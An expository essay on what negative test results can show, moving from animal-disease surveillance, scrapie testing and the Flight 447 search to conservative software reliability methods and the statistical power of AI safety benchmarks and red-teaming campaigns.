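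Wahlström and colleagues had raised the second possibility before anyone knew of the case. Their estimate of r, 13.5% a year, was hard to reconcile with so many years of finding nothing, because it gives a country only a 23% chance of staying free of the parasite for a decade. They wrote that either the estimate was too high or the parasite might already be present below the design prevalence. They added that the parasite had spread very slowly in Japan.

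They had also tested how much the result depended on the design prevalence for foxes:

| Design prevalence in foxes | Chance that 305 foxes raise an alarm | Sweden free in 2009 | Norway free in 2009 | Finland free in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 71% | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 11% | 54% | 35% | 98% |

The second column again assumes an 80% detection rate. In its last row, S is below r, so fox testing alone could not have kept up with new introductions.

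The 99% was therefore the probability that the parasite was present in fewer than 1% of foxes, a narrower claim than most readers would have assumed. Sweden tested 2,962 foxes over the ten years. If 1% had carried the parasite throughout, the laboratories would almost certainly have found it, but if 0.05% had, there was a 31% chance they would have found nothing. For the import rules, a rare infection mattered as much as a common one, because the parasite is considered impossible to eradicate once it is established. One case can't show which explanation is right, but it gives readers a reason to ask for the design prevalence (here 1%) whenever anyone reports a high probability of freedom from infection.

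Finland's probability of freedom appears unaffected because Wahlström and colleagues lowered the design prevalence only for foxes. Biologists in Finland also dissected about 2,000 rodents in a typical year, and these contributed more to the sensitivity than the foxes did. But a parasite that was twenty times rarer in foxes would presumably also be rarer in the voles they eat, and Finland's probability of freedom would then fall too.

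The rodents also show how much a single detection step can matter. In Sweden, people without specialist training did the dissections, and the researchers assumed that these people would notice only a tenth as many infections as the Finnish biologists. A sample of a thousand Swedish rodents gave a yearly sensitivity of 0.20, but it would have been 0.88 with expert dissection. Inspectors examined 47,310 wild boar in 2009 and got tens of thousands of negative results, but all the examinations together had only a 3% chance of revealing the parasite.

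Many of these sensitivities were expert guesses, unlike those in the cancer trial. Meletis and colleagues point out that such guesses are hard to refute, since a missed infection is compatible with any sensitivity below 100%. Analysts who use a scenario tree at least write each guess down, so others can change it and see how the result changes.

### Scrapie: a test that works better in the laboratory

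Scrapie is a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats. Laboratories test for it after death by looking in the brainstem for prions, an abnormal form of a protein that accumulates in the animal. In the European Union, a country can gain "negligible risk" status for classical scrapie if, for at least seven years, it has found no cases and has tested enough animals each year to have a 95% chance of detecting the disease at a prevalence above 0.1%. This 95% is the sensitivity S, not the probability that the country is free of scrapie.

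Slovenia applied in 2023, and Di Piazza, Ru and colleagues (2024) assessed its scrapie tests for the European Food Safety Authority in *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*. They divided the animals by species and by whether they had been slaughtered for food. Across the EU, scrapie was 1.6 times as common in animals that had died or been culled as in those slaughtered for food, so a negative result from an animal that had died or been culled counted for more.

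In an official evaluation of sensitivity, the approved laboratory tests detected at least 245 of 246 positive brainstem samples, or 99.6%. But when researchers culled whole goat herds and compared the screening tests with more thorough ones, the screening tests found only 47%, 53% or 64% of the infected animals, depending on the study.

One reason is the stage of infection. In sheep with the highly susceptible VRQ/VRQ genotype, the prion first appears in the gut and then spreads to the lymph nodes. It becomes detectable in the brain only after seven to ten months, so a brainstem sample from an animal infected more recently will probably be negative. In other genotypes the prion seems to spread more slowly, and in some it may never reach the lymph nodes.

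Genotype matters for another reason in goats. The tests use antibodies that attach to the protein, and some goats have variants that change the attachment site. The official evaluation could not have revealed this because it used only sheep samples. Sampling can also cause errors. In cattle with a related disease, taking the sample six millimetres from the right spot cut detectable prion to a third.

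Di Piazza and colleagues had no field measurements for sheep, so they repeated the calculation with several sensitivities. If the test detected at least 90% of infected animals, Slovenia met the standard in every year from 2016 to 2023. At 80%, it met the standard only in 2016, 2021 and 2023. In 2022, for example, Slovenia had about 9,700 eligible animals, of which roughly ten would be infected at the design prevalence, and it tested about a third of the total. With the central estimates of risk, the chance of finding at least one infected animal was 97% at a sensitivity of 90%, just under 95% at 80%, and about 81% at 50%. If the goat studies are a fair guide to sheep, Slovenia was testing too few animals.

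Using one average sensitivity for all these genotypes and stages is usually legitimate here because each test is on a different animal. An infected sheep that the test can't detect tells us little about whether it could detect the next one. But an AI model with an undetectable type of hazard still has that type on the tenth run, so using an average there makes repeated negative results seem stronger than they are. The average also fails for animals when the infected ones are all hard to detect for the same reason. If scrapie had reached Slovenia only recently, or only in goats whose variant the antibodies can't recognise, thousands of further samples could all miss it.

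## What can be concluded when the sensitivity is unknown?

The analysts who assessed Slovenia's scrapie tests did not know how often the tests detected infected sheep, so they repeated their calculation with several sensitivities and got several answers. If a tester can say how plausible each sensitivity is, they can combine such answers into one probability.

Suppose a hazard has a prior probability of 20% and the test for it never raises false alarms. The tester is 80% sure that the test works, with a sensitivity of 0.9. Otherwise it is blind, with a sensitivity of zero, perhaps because someone set it up wrongly. If the hazard has no influence on whether the test works, 1,000 such cases divide up like this:

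| | Cases | Negative results |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present, test works | 160 | 16 |
| Hazard present, test blind | 40 | 40 |
| No hazard, test works | 640 | 640 |
| No hazard, test blind | 160 | 160 |

The hazard is present in 56 of the 856 cases with a negative result, or 6.5%. Repeating the test would eventually raise an alarm in 16 of these 56 cases but never in the other 40, so the probability can't fall below 40 out of 840, or 4.8%. The three-type example had the same minimum because 4% of cases there had a type C hazard, which the test also could not detect.

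A negative result also raises the probability that the test is blind from 20% to 23.4%, because the test is blind in 200 of the 856 cases with a negative result. More negative results on the same case cannot raise this probability above 23.8%, because the case may contain no hazard, and then a working test would also give negative results.

Negative results on many different cases cast more doubt on the test. If ten AI models each have an independent 20% chance of the hazard, a working test would return negative results on all ten only 14% of the time. After ten negative results, the probability that the test is blind rises to 65%. Each model then has a 13.8% chance of having the hazard, more than twice the chance if the tester had stopped after one model. This assumes that the tester is sure of the 20% figure. A tester who is unsure how common the hazard is might reasonably conclude that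 it is rare.

A better way to find out whether the test works is to run it on a positive control. If it detects the control, it isn't blind, and after one negative result there is a 2.4% probability that the hazard is present. If it misses the control, the probability that it is blind rises to 71%, and after a negative result there is a 15.7% probability that the hazard is present.

### The silent beacons of Flight 447

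Stone and colleagues faced doubtful tests when they mapped the possible locations of Air France Flight 447. The plane carried two flight recorders, each with a beacon that should have started signalling on contact with water. Two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days, until the batteries had probably run out, and heard nothing. Investigators at first took this as evidence that the plane was elsewhere, so they sent a ship with sonar to an area that the listening ships had not covered. They found nothing there either.

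To work out how much the silence lowered the probability of the places the ships had covered, Stone and colleagues estimated that the receivers had a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres. They would not go above 90% because past searches had shown that manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. Records from earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they survived or failed together, it was 0.72. Stone and colleagues gave the second possibility three times the weight of the first and got a sensitivity of 0.77, so silence multiplied the probability of a covered place by 0.23, before rescaling.

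Most of that 0.23 comes from the chance that both beacons had failed, which was 0.16 on the same figures. So if the wreck was in a covered place, there was about a 70% chance that the ships had heard nothing because both beacons had failed.

Stone and colleagues applied the factor of 0.23 for each search path that passed within 1,730 metres of a point. For a point near two paths, applying it twice gives 0.05. But dead beacons are silent on every pass, and calculating each possibility separately gives about 0.17. The calculation therefore reduced the probability of the most thoroughly searched places too much, for the same reason that an average sensitivity can't be used twice.

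The team had enough doubts about the beacons to draw a second map, which assumed that both had failed. This map reversed the reduction in probability that the team had applied to the covered area after detecting no signal there, and the wreck turned out to be in one of the map's most probable places. When investigators recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a fully charged battery, it still gave no signal.

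With two maps, the searchers have to decide which one to believe. Stone (2014) says in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* that it would have been better to calculate the joint probability of each location and of beacon failure, which would have produced a single map and a probability that the beacons had failed. Crossing off the area already searched would have been the worst option. Welsh (2014) points out in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that searchers who took the earlier search as proof that the wreck wasn't there would never have found it.

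The search of the sea surface raised a similar problem. Aircraft and ships searched for almost six days before finding any debris, although debris was certainly there. Stone and colleagues thought this delay very unlikely if the search had worked as well as their calculations implied, so they assigned a 70% probability that it had been ineffective for unknown reasons. The failure to find debris could then lower the weight of any location by at most 30% before rescaling. When a hazard is certain to be present, a negative result is evidence that the test is insensitive, as when a test misses a positive control.

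### What must a positive control share with the hazard?

The sonar crews happened to detect oil drums and other small objects on the seabed, which served as positive controls by confirming that the sonar was working. Since a field of aircraft debris is larger than a drum, a sonar that could detect a drum could probably detect the debris.

The listening ships had no such check. Lowering a new beacon to the seabed and listening for it would have been an obvious one, but it would have misled them. Hearing the beacon clearly would have shown that the receivers worked at that depth, but the new beacon would not have been through the crash that silenced the real ones.

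Detection often takes several steps, and a control sample tests only the steps it goes through. In Sweden, the estimated chance of detecting the fox tapeworm in an infected pig was 0.8%. If the laboratory had recognised the parasite in all of a hundred planted samples, that estimate would have risen only to about 2%, because inspectors would still have missed most infected pigs or sent no sample. The official evaluation of scrapie tests was limited in the same way, because it used only brain samples already known to be positive.

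A good control therefore has to start where the real hazard would and be at least as hard to detect. The people running the test should not know which case is the control, or they may look harder than usual. They also need to run the test on cases without the hazard, since a test that always raises an alarm will detect every control.

Detecting one control shows that the test's sensitivity is above zero, but not that it is 0.9. If every sensitivity from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand and the test detects all of k controls, its expected sensitivity becomes (k + 1)/(k + 2), which is 0.67 after one control and 0.92 after ten. With a 20% prior probability of a hazard and no false alarms, one negative result would then lower that probability to 7.7% if the test had detected one control, or 2.0% if it had detected ten.

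These figures apply only to hazards like the control. The test in the three-type example would detect about 90% of type A controls. A tester who used 0.9 as the sensitivity for the hazard as a whole would calculate a 2.4% probability that the hazard is present after one negative result, when the correct probability is 9.1%. After two negative results, the tester would calculate 0.2% instead of 6.5%.

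Detecting a type A control is some evidence that the test can also detect type C, because it rules out faults that would make the test miss everything. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the whole test is broken and, if it isn't, a 30% chance that it can't detect type C. Detecting the type A control raises the probability that the test can detect type C from 63% to 70%. To raise it further, the tester needs a type C control. AI evaluators likewise need controls for each category of danger.

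### Can the detections show how much was missed?

Without suitable controls, a tester might try to estimate how many hazards the test missed from the ones it found. If several runs detect the same hazards repeatedly, the test has probably missed few, but if most hazards turn up only once, it has probably missed many more. Ecologists use this reasoning to count animals. They set traps on several occasions, mark the animals they catch, and use the numbers caught once, twice and so on to estimate how many they never caught.

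Capture-recapture cannot reliably estimate the size of a population when some animals are harder to catch than others and nobody knows by how much. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models can predict essentially the same captures from populations of very different sizes. Population size is then non-identifiable, which means that even unlimited data of the same kind could not determine it.

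Link later gave a simple example, in a reply printed with *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006). Ecologists trap on four occasions. In one population, three quarters of the animals have a 1/4 chance of being caught each time and the rest have a 3/4 chance. In the other, the chances follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 1.5. The expected numbers are:

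| | Two groups of animals | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Caught once | 28 | 28 |
| Caught twice | 18 | 18 |
| Caught three times | 12 | 12 |
| Caught four times | 7 | 7 |
| Never caught | 20 | 63 |
| Total | 85 | 128 |

The expected counts depend only on the number of animals and on the averages of p, p², p³ and p⁴ across them, where p is an animal's capture probability. An animal is caught exactly once in four occasions with probability 4p(1 − p)³, which expands to terms in these powers with no constant, and the same is true for two, three and four captures. Each of the four averages in the Beta population is exactly two thirds of its value in the other population, so a Beta population one and a half times as large produces the same expected counts.

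Trapping on a fifth occasion would distinguish these two populations, but other pairs would still match. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives a pair that match for up to nine occasions. Assuming that every animal can be caught doesn't help either. In one of the paper's examples, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once in six occasions, but ecologists who caught 100 animals could still infer that they had missed either 22 or 15. In another example, two standard models predict almost identical counts over five occasions, but one implies that 83 animals were missed and the other 156.

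If the animals were hazards and the occasions were runs of a test, the first example would not determine whether four runs together detect 76% of hazards or 51%. For a new case with a 20% prior probability of a hazard, four negative results would lower that probability to 5.6% if the runs detect 76% of hazards and to 11.0% if they detect 51%.

Holzmann and colleagues reply that the problem disappears if the analyst knows what kind of distribution the capture probabilities follow. Three capture occasions are enough for a Beta distribution, and four for two groups. Link accepts the mathematics but finds it "not very reassuring". Both populations in the table meet these requirements, and the capture data don't favor either one. Link recommends finding out what makes some animals harder to catch and accounting for it. For a hazard test, that means measuring the sensitivity for each type of hazard.

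*Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that one way of estimating the undetected fraction from the detections converges to a lower bound on it. Unfortunately, someone worried about missed hazards needs an upper bound.

### Stating only the beliefs one can defend

If the data can't show how sensitivity is distributed, we have to assume something about it. Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, have developed a cautious method for this, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability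 of Software-Based Systems*, motivate this kind of work by observing that one can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, prove a theorem about whether a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in its intended use. An imperfect program has some probability of failing each time it has to act. This probability plays the part of a sensitivity, because it is the chance that one test reveals the problem. The assessor states two beliefs:

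- the program is perfect with probability θ
- its probability of failure is at least y with probability x

After n tests without a failure, the probability that the program is perfect is at least

θ / (1 − x + x(1 − y)^n)

The least favourable prior puts probability x at exactly y, where failures are as rare as the second belief allows. It puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ − x, just above zero, where tests almost never reveal a failure.

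The theorem also applies to the example of the test that might be blind. The probability of no hazard, θ, is 0.8. The probability that the hazard is present and the test works is 0.16, so x = 0.16 and y = 0.9. With n = 1, the formula gives 93.5%, so the hazard's probability after one negative result is at most 6.5%. This bound holds as long as the tester is 80% sure that the sensitivity is *at least* 0.9, even if they don't believe that it must be either 0.9 or zero.

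*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method by finding the least favourable prior when the assessor has stated the probabilities of any number of ranges of failure probability, and when some of the tests have failed. In one example, an assessor who initially thinks every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely needs 4,602 tests without a failure to be 99% sure that the program will handle its next 46 tasks. An assessor who takes only the probabilities of three ranges from that prior, and assumes the worst within each, needs 46,861. As the ranges get narrower, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer.

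In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that an assessor can use this method and still be too optimistic. They consider a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail in two ways, by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger. If the monitor has never failed, it makes no difference whether the assessor distinguishes the two, but after a failure it can matter a great deal. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who takes into account which kind of mistake it was needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who only counts mistakes. The type matters because a reliable monitor might almost never make one of the two kinds of mistake, so a single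 mistake of that kind would be strong evidence that the monitor is unreliable. When the type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the worst-case confidence for each possible type and using the lowest.

They also drop the assumption that successive results are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about this assumption, the worst-case confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failures may only mean that conditions have stayed easy, and even a monitor that fails too often overall can be quite likely to produce one.

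### Does assuming the worst make testing worthless?

The theorem of Zhao and colleagues can give discouraging results. Suppose an assessor thinks that a program has a 50% chance of being perfect and a 1% chance of failing at least once per thousand uses. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the guaranteed probability of perfection is 50.3%. After 100,000 it is 50.5%, and no amount of testing can raise it above 50.51%. One could object that a method is too cautious to be useful if 100,000 successful tests barely change its result.

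Zhao and colleagues accept that this result is of little practical interest, but reply that assessors usually believe more than they have stated. They say an assessor should look at the least favourable priors and exclude any that no reasonable person would hold. The assessor must do this before the tests, because nobody may change a prior just to get a better answer. Zhao and colleagues exclude priors that concentrate probability on exact values other than zero. As an illustration, they then allow only single-peaked Beta distributions for the imperfect programs. With the same two beliefs, 100,000 successful tests now raise the probability of perfection from 50% to 96%.

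Nearly all of this improvement comes from ruling out faults that are almost undetectable. Under the least favourable prior that remains, an imperfect program has only a 0.4% chance of failing less than once in a million uses. This assumption may be reasonable for some software, though Zhao and colleagues don't claim that their numbers are realistic. It would not be reasonable for a tester who suspects a blind spot, because it treats almost undetectable faults as very unlikely.

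Another reply is to ask a different question. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, calculate the chance that a program will keep working, whether or not it is perfect. Suppose the assessor's only belief is that the software in a fleet of cars has a 50% chance of being free of faults, and the fleet has just completed a year without a failure. If faulty software would survive a year with probability u, the chance of a second year without a failure is

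(1 + u²)/(1 + u)

This is lowest, at 83%, when u is about 0.41. Very faulty software would probably have failed in the first year, and software with a very rare fault will probably survive the second. Strigini (2023) makes the same point in workshop slides, which say that long safe operation shows that even an unlucky system "cannot be very bad". The guarantee weakens as the assessor looks further ahead, falling back to 50% for the distant future.

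This answers the objection for software tested under the conditions in which people will use it, because a fault that tests seldom reveal will then seldom cause harm. It doesn't help with a blood test that misses most melanomas, because being hard to detect in blood doesn't make a melanoma less dangerous.

Treating every failure probability as equally likely, instead of assuming the worst case, can give too much confidence in the software. The assumption looks cautious because it implies that faulty software fails half the time on average. But software that bad would fail almost at once, so a few successes seem to rule it out. With a 50% prior probability of no faults, 1,000 successes would give a 99.95% chance of 1,000 more, compared with 83% in the worst case. Similarly, assuming that a hazard would be easy to detect can make a negative test result more reassuring than it should be.

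Strigini and Povyakalo write that pessimism prevents dangerous errors but can make a prediction useless. With only two ranges of belief, a single failure can reduce the guaranteed reliability to zero, however many successes surround it. Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider it misguided to call this result too conservative, because the calculation is only as pessimistic as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow. An assessor who wants a higher guaranteed reliability needs evidence that rules out the bad possibilities.

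Positive controls can supply such evidence for a hazard test. Suppose a tester is 80% sure that the sensitivity is at least 0.9 and assumes nothing more about it. After one negative result, the tester can conclude only that the hazard's probability is at most 6.5%, because the remaining 20% probability could all fall on a sensitivity of zero. If the test also detects one control that is as hard to detect as the hazard, the sensitivity cannot be zero. The worst case for that 20% is then a sensitivity of about 0.42, which lowers the upper limit on the hazard's probability to 3.6%.

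## How rare a behaviour can a clean run of tests exclude?

Some hazards are behaviours that an AI model shows only occasionally, such as giving dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in a thousand. A tester who recognises every harmful output can calculate the sensitivity of a run of prompts from the rate of the behaviour and the number of prompts, without a positive control.

Suppose the model produces a harmful output with probability p on each prompt, independently of the others. All n outputs in a run are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. Like a year's tests of Swedish foxes, the run counts as one test, with sensitivity

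s = 1 − (1 − p)^n

AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model without the behaviour never produces a harmful output, f is zero, and a clean run of 520 prompts changes a prior of 20% as follows:

| Rate of harmful outputs | Sensitivity of the run | Probability of the behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41% | 12.9% |
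| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 19.2% |

The prompts and effort are the same in all three rows. A test can therefore be excellent at detecting one type of hazard and nearly useless for another just because models show the second type less often.

### The rule of three

A tester who doesn't know the rate of a behaviour can work out how high it could be without making a clean run surprising. The limit is usually set at the rate p for which n tests would all be clean only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is roughly 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in their 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" For 520 clean prompts, the exact limit is 0.57%, or 1 in 174.

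*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the upper limit on the risk ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations.

The 95% in the rule isn't the probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what was expected before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, a new contrast agent for X-rays. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old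 risk. But a doctor who had expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and had been 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, would now be 95% sure that it was below 0.11%.

That doctor had an old agent to compare with. Without one, an analyst might use a prior that looks neutral. Winkler and colleagues show that such priors disagree badly when no events have been observed. After ten clean cases, the rate has a 95% chance of being below a limit that can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on which of these priors the analyst picks.

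Using the upper limit to be cautious can also backfire, because overstating the false-alarm rate makes an alarm look less serious than it is. The newborn daughter of one of the three researchers was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the upper limit of 3/13,000 as the false-alarm rate, she had about a 2% chance of having the disorder, compared with about 5% using the researchers' own best estimate of the rate.

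### Testing against a threshold

The same arithmetic can start from a rate that someone considers too high. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of absence as a one-sided test. The tester sets a threshold p₀, runs n independent trials, counts the successes, and asks whether the count is low enough to conclude that the model's true success rate is below p₀. "Absent" means rarer than p₀, just as "free of the tapeworm" meant that fewer than 1% of Swedish foxes were infected.

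At a 5% risk of error, 299 trials without a success are enough to conclude that a model's success rate is below a threshold of 1%. A hundred are too few, because a model that succeeded exactly 1% of the time would get through them without a success 37% of the time. Even with 299 trials, a model with a true rate of 0.5% will succeed at least once 78% of the time, and the tester then won't be able to conclude that its rate is below the threshold.

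Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results lacked the statistical power to support the policy claims that accompanied them. They also give corrections for testing many capabilities at once.

A sequential probability ratio test can reduce the number of trials needed. The tester chooses one rate that would be too high and another that would be acceptable, updates the likelihood ratio of the first to the second after every trial, and stops when the ratio crosses a limit. Suppose the two rates are 1% and 0.5% and the limit for declaring the model acceptable is 1/20. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.995, so an unbroken clean run reaches the limit after 595 trials. A trial in which the model shows the capability doubles the ratio, and offsetting it takes about 138 more clean trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi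 report that their version gives the same guarantees as a fixed number of trials, with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

### A rate against half that rate

Kaur also compares two rates that are both above zero. A model with elevated risk produces harmful outputs at rate p, and a model with acceptable risk does so at rate rp. Kaur mostly sets r to 0.5, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. The question is then whether a clean run favours a rate of 0.5p over a rate of p.

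The acceptable model can now raise alarms too, and in the terms used so far these are false alarms. A run of n prompts has s = 1 − (1 − p)^n and f = 1 − (1 − rp)^n, so the likelihood ratio of a clean run is

((1 − p)/(1 − rp))^n

If a model produces harm at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a run of 520 prompts has a 41% chance (s) of showing at least one harmful output. For a model with half that rate (r = 0.5), the chance is 23% (f). The likelihood ratio for a clean run is therefore 0.77, which lowers a 20% prior that the model has the higher rate to 16.2%. If the alternative were a model that never produced harm, the ratio would be 0.59 and the prior would fall to 12.9%. The ratio with r = 0.5 is roughly the square root of the ratio with a harmless alternative, so the tester needs about twice as many prompts for the same effect.

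Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the most that any single result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. The ceiling has separate values for evidence of safety and evidence of danger. A completely clean run is the strongest evidence of safety a benchmark can provide, and rescoring or reformatting the same results cannot raise the ceiling.

Two theorems follow. Let N be the largest number of independent prompts that anyone could feasibly run, and let τ again be the likelihood ratio that a clean run has to reach. The boundary lies at about

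p_min = −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

If the harm rate is above p_min, some feasible number of prompts will do, and the tester can calculate it beforehand. If the rate is below p_min, no feasible benchmark can produce a clean run that reaches τ, however varied its prompts are. With N = 100,000, τ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000. These are the numbers of prompts that have to come back clean:

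| Harm rate under elevated risk | To halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The second theorem's impossibility result holds only for a given N. A laboratory that ran ten million prompts would lower the boundary by a factor of a hundred. The rate also depends on the scoring rule, as Kaur points out, because a judge that flags borderline outputs will record a higher rate, which can put a category back above the boundary.

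### When does one harmful output outweigh a clean run?

One harmful output among n prompts has a likelihood ratio of 1/r × ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))^(n − 1). For 520 prompts and a rate of 1 in 1,000, it multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 1.54, while a clean run multiplies them by 0.77. The harmful output is the stronger evidence. At higher rates the order reverses, and the two results carry equal weight at a crossing rate of about

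ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

which is 1 in 750 for 520 prompts. Kaur uses this to argue against people who dismiss safety benchmarks. At a rate of 1 in 100, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm, measured on a logarithmic scale.

At this rate, both results in that comparison favour the safer hypothesis. A model with elevated risk would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and an acceptable one between two and three. Seeing only one therefore divides the odds of elevated risk by about 7, and seeing none divides them by about 14. According to Kaur, a single harmful output counts against the model only at rates below twice the crossing rate, or about 1 in 375.

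None of this applies if the alternative is a rate of zero, because a single genuine harmful output then rules out that alternative, however many clean runs there are. Kaur treats this as the separate question of whether the model can produce the output under any procedure. A reproduced example is strong evidence that it can, while a clean benchmark is almost no evidence that it can't.

### Eight benchmarks

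Kaur compared the sizes of eight evaluation suites with these requirements. The harm rates are Kaur's assumptions, not results from the suites, and not all of the suites measure harm. For instance, the 250 XSTest prompts that Kaur counted are safe prompts, which test whether a model refuses too much. The audit therefore examines what a suite of a given size could show and doesn't rank the suites by quality.

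If a model shows the behaviour on 1 in 100 prompts, seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of a falsely clean run below 5%. At 1 in 1,000, none of them does. A model with that rate would have a clean run on AdvBench 59% of the time, and on the largest suite, with 2,100 questions, 12% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, the largest suite would have to be about 33 times as big to reduce the chance of a clean run to 50%.

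Comparing two models takes even more prompts. If an update halved a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, the suites would have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

### What counts as one trial?

Testers who can't run more prompts can look for a better procedure. The two rates in Kaur's reporting form, q₁ for a model with elevated risk and q₀ for an acceptable one, are s and f for a single trial. In one illustration, a skilled red-teaming campaign has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, so one failed campaign divides the odds of elevated risk by nine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same.

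If the campaign also succeeds against 90% of acceptable models, its failure leaves the odds unchanged. With q₀ = 0.85, five failed campaigns together are slightly weaker evidence than one failed campaign with q₀ = 0.1. An attack success rate measures only q₁, so the rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

Here, one trial is a whole red-teaming campaign. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last answer, has run one trial, because the probes all come from the same few ideas. If those ideas were wrong, most of the probes would probably miss the hazard together. A second trial requires someone else to start from the beginning, or the same automated procedure to start from a new random seed, with nothing carried over. Even then, multiplying the likelihood ratios overstates the evidence that the hazard is absent if all red-teamers tend to overlook the same types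 of hazard.

Prompts in a fixed benchmark can depend on one another too, because their writers often produce many variants of one template. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of responses in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between responses in the same cluster. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent responses. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. The design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258, or 5.9, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as about 407 independent ones.

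The loss can be much greater. The questions in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, come from a limited set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9 and the design effect about 40, so the benchmark was worth about 130 independent questions. The scores of three leading models were too close to rank. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) also finds dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks.

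Clustering makes falsely clean runs more common. Suppose 520 prompts consist of 52 families of ten paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. The design effect is 1.9, so the prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. Using 274 as n in (1 − p)^n gives a 6.4% chance of missing a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate. If the rate varies between families according to a Beta distribution, the chance is 2.6%, still nearly five times the 0.5% for independent prompts. This is another case of Jensen's inequality, because a paraphrase of a prompt that didn't elicit harm probably won't elicit it either.

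Some reports leave the unit unclear. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and didn't say how many of them were harmful. Readers can estimate how many prompts are risky, but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

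### Rates too low to count

Rare behaviours matter because people send models many requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. A failure rate of 0.57%, the upper limit from 520 clean prompts, would mean about 5,700 harmful outputs in a million requests.

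Sampling each prompt several times catches some failures that a single pass misses. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), about 5.5% of responses were failures even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. If a prompt elicits a failure 5.5% of the time, three samples will show no failure 84% of the time.

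At much lower rates, counting failures requires many more samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that two thousand samples per model typically contain no failure. By the rule of three, that puts an upper limit of 0.15% on the rate, but it can't show whether further training has made failures rarer. The paper proposes reversing the effect of that training on the model's output scores until failures become common, measuring them there, and using the result to estimate the rate in the real model.

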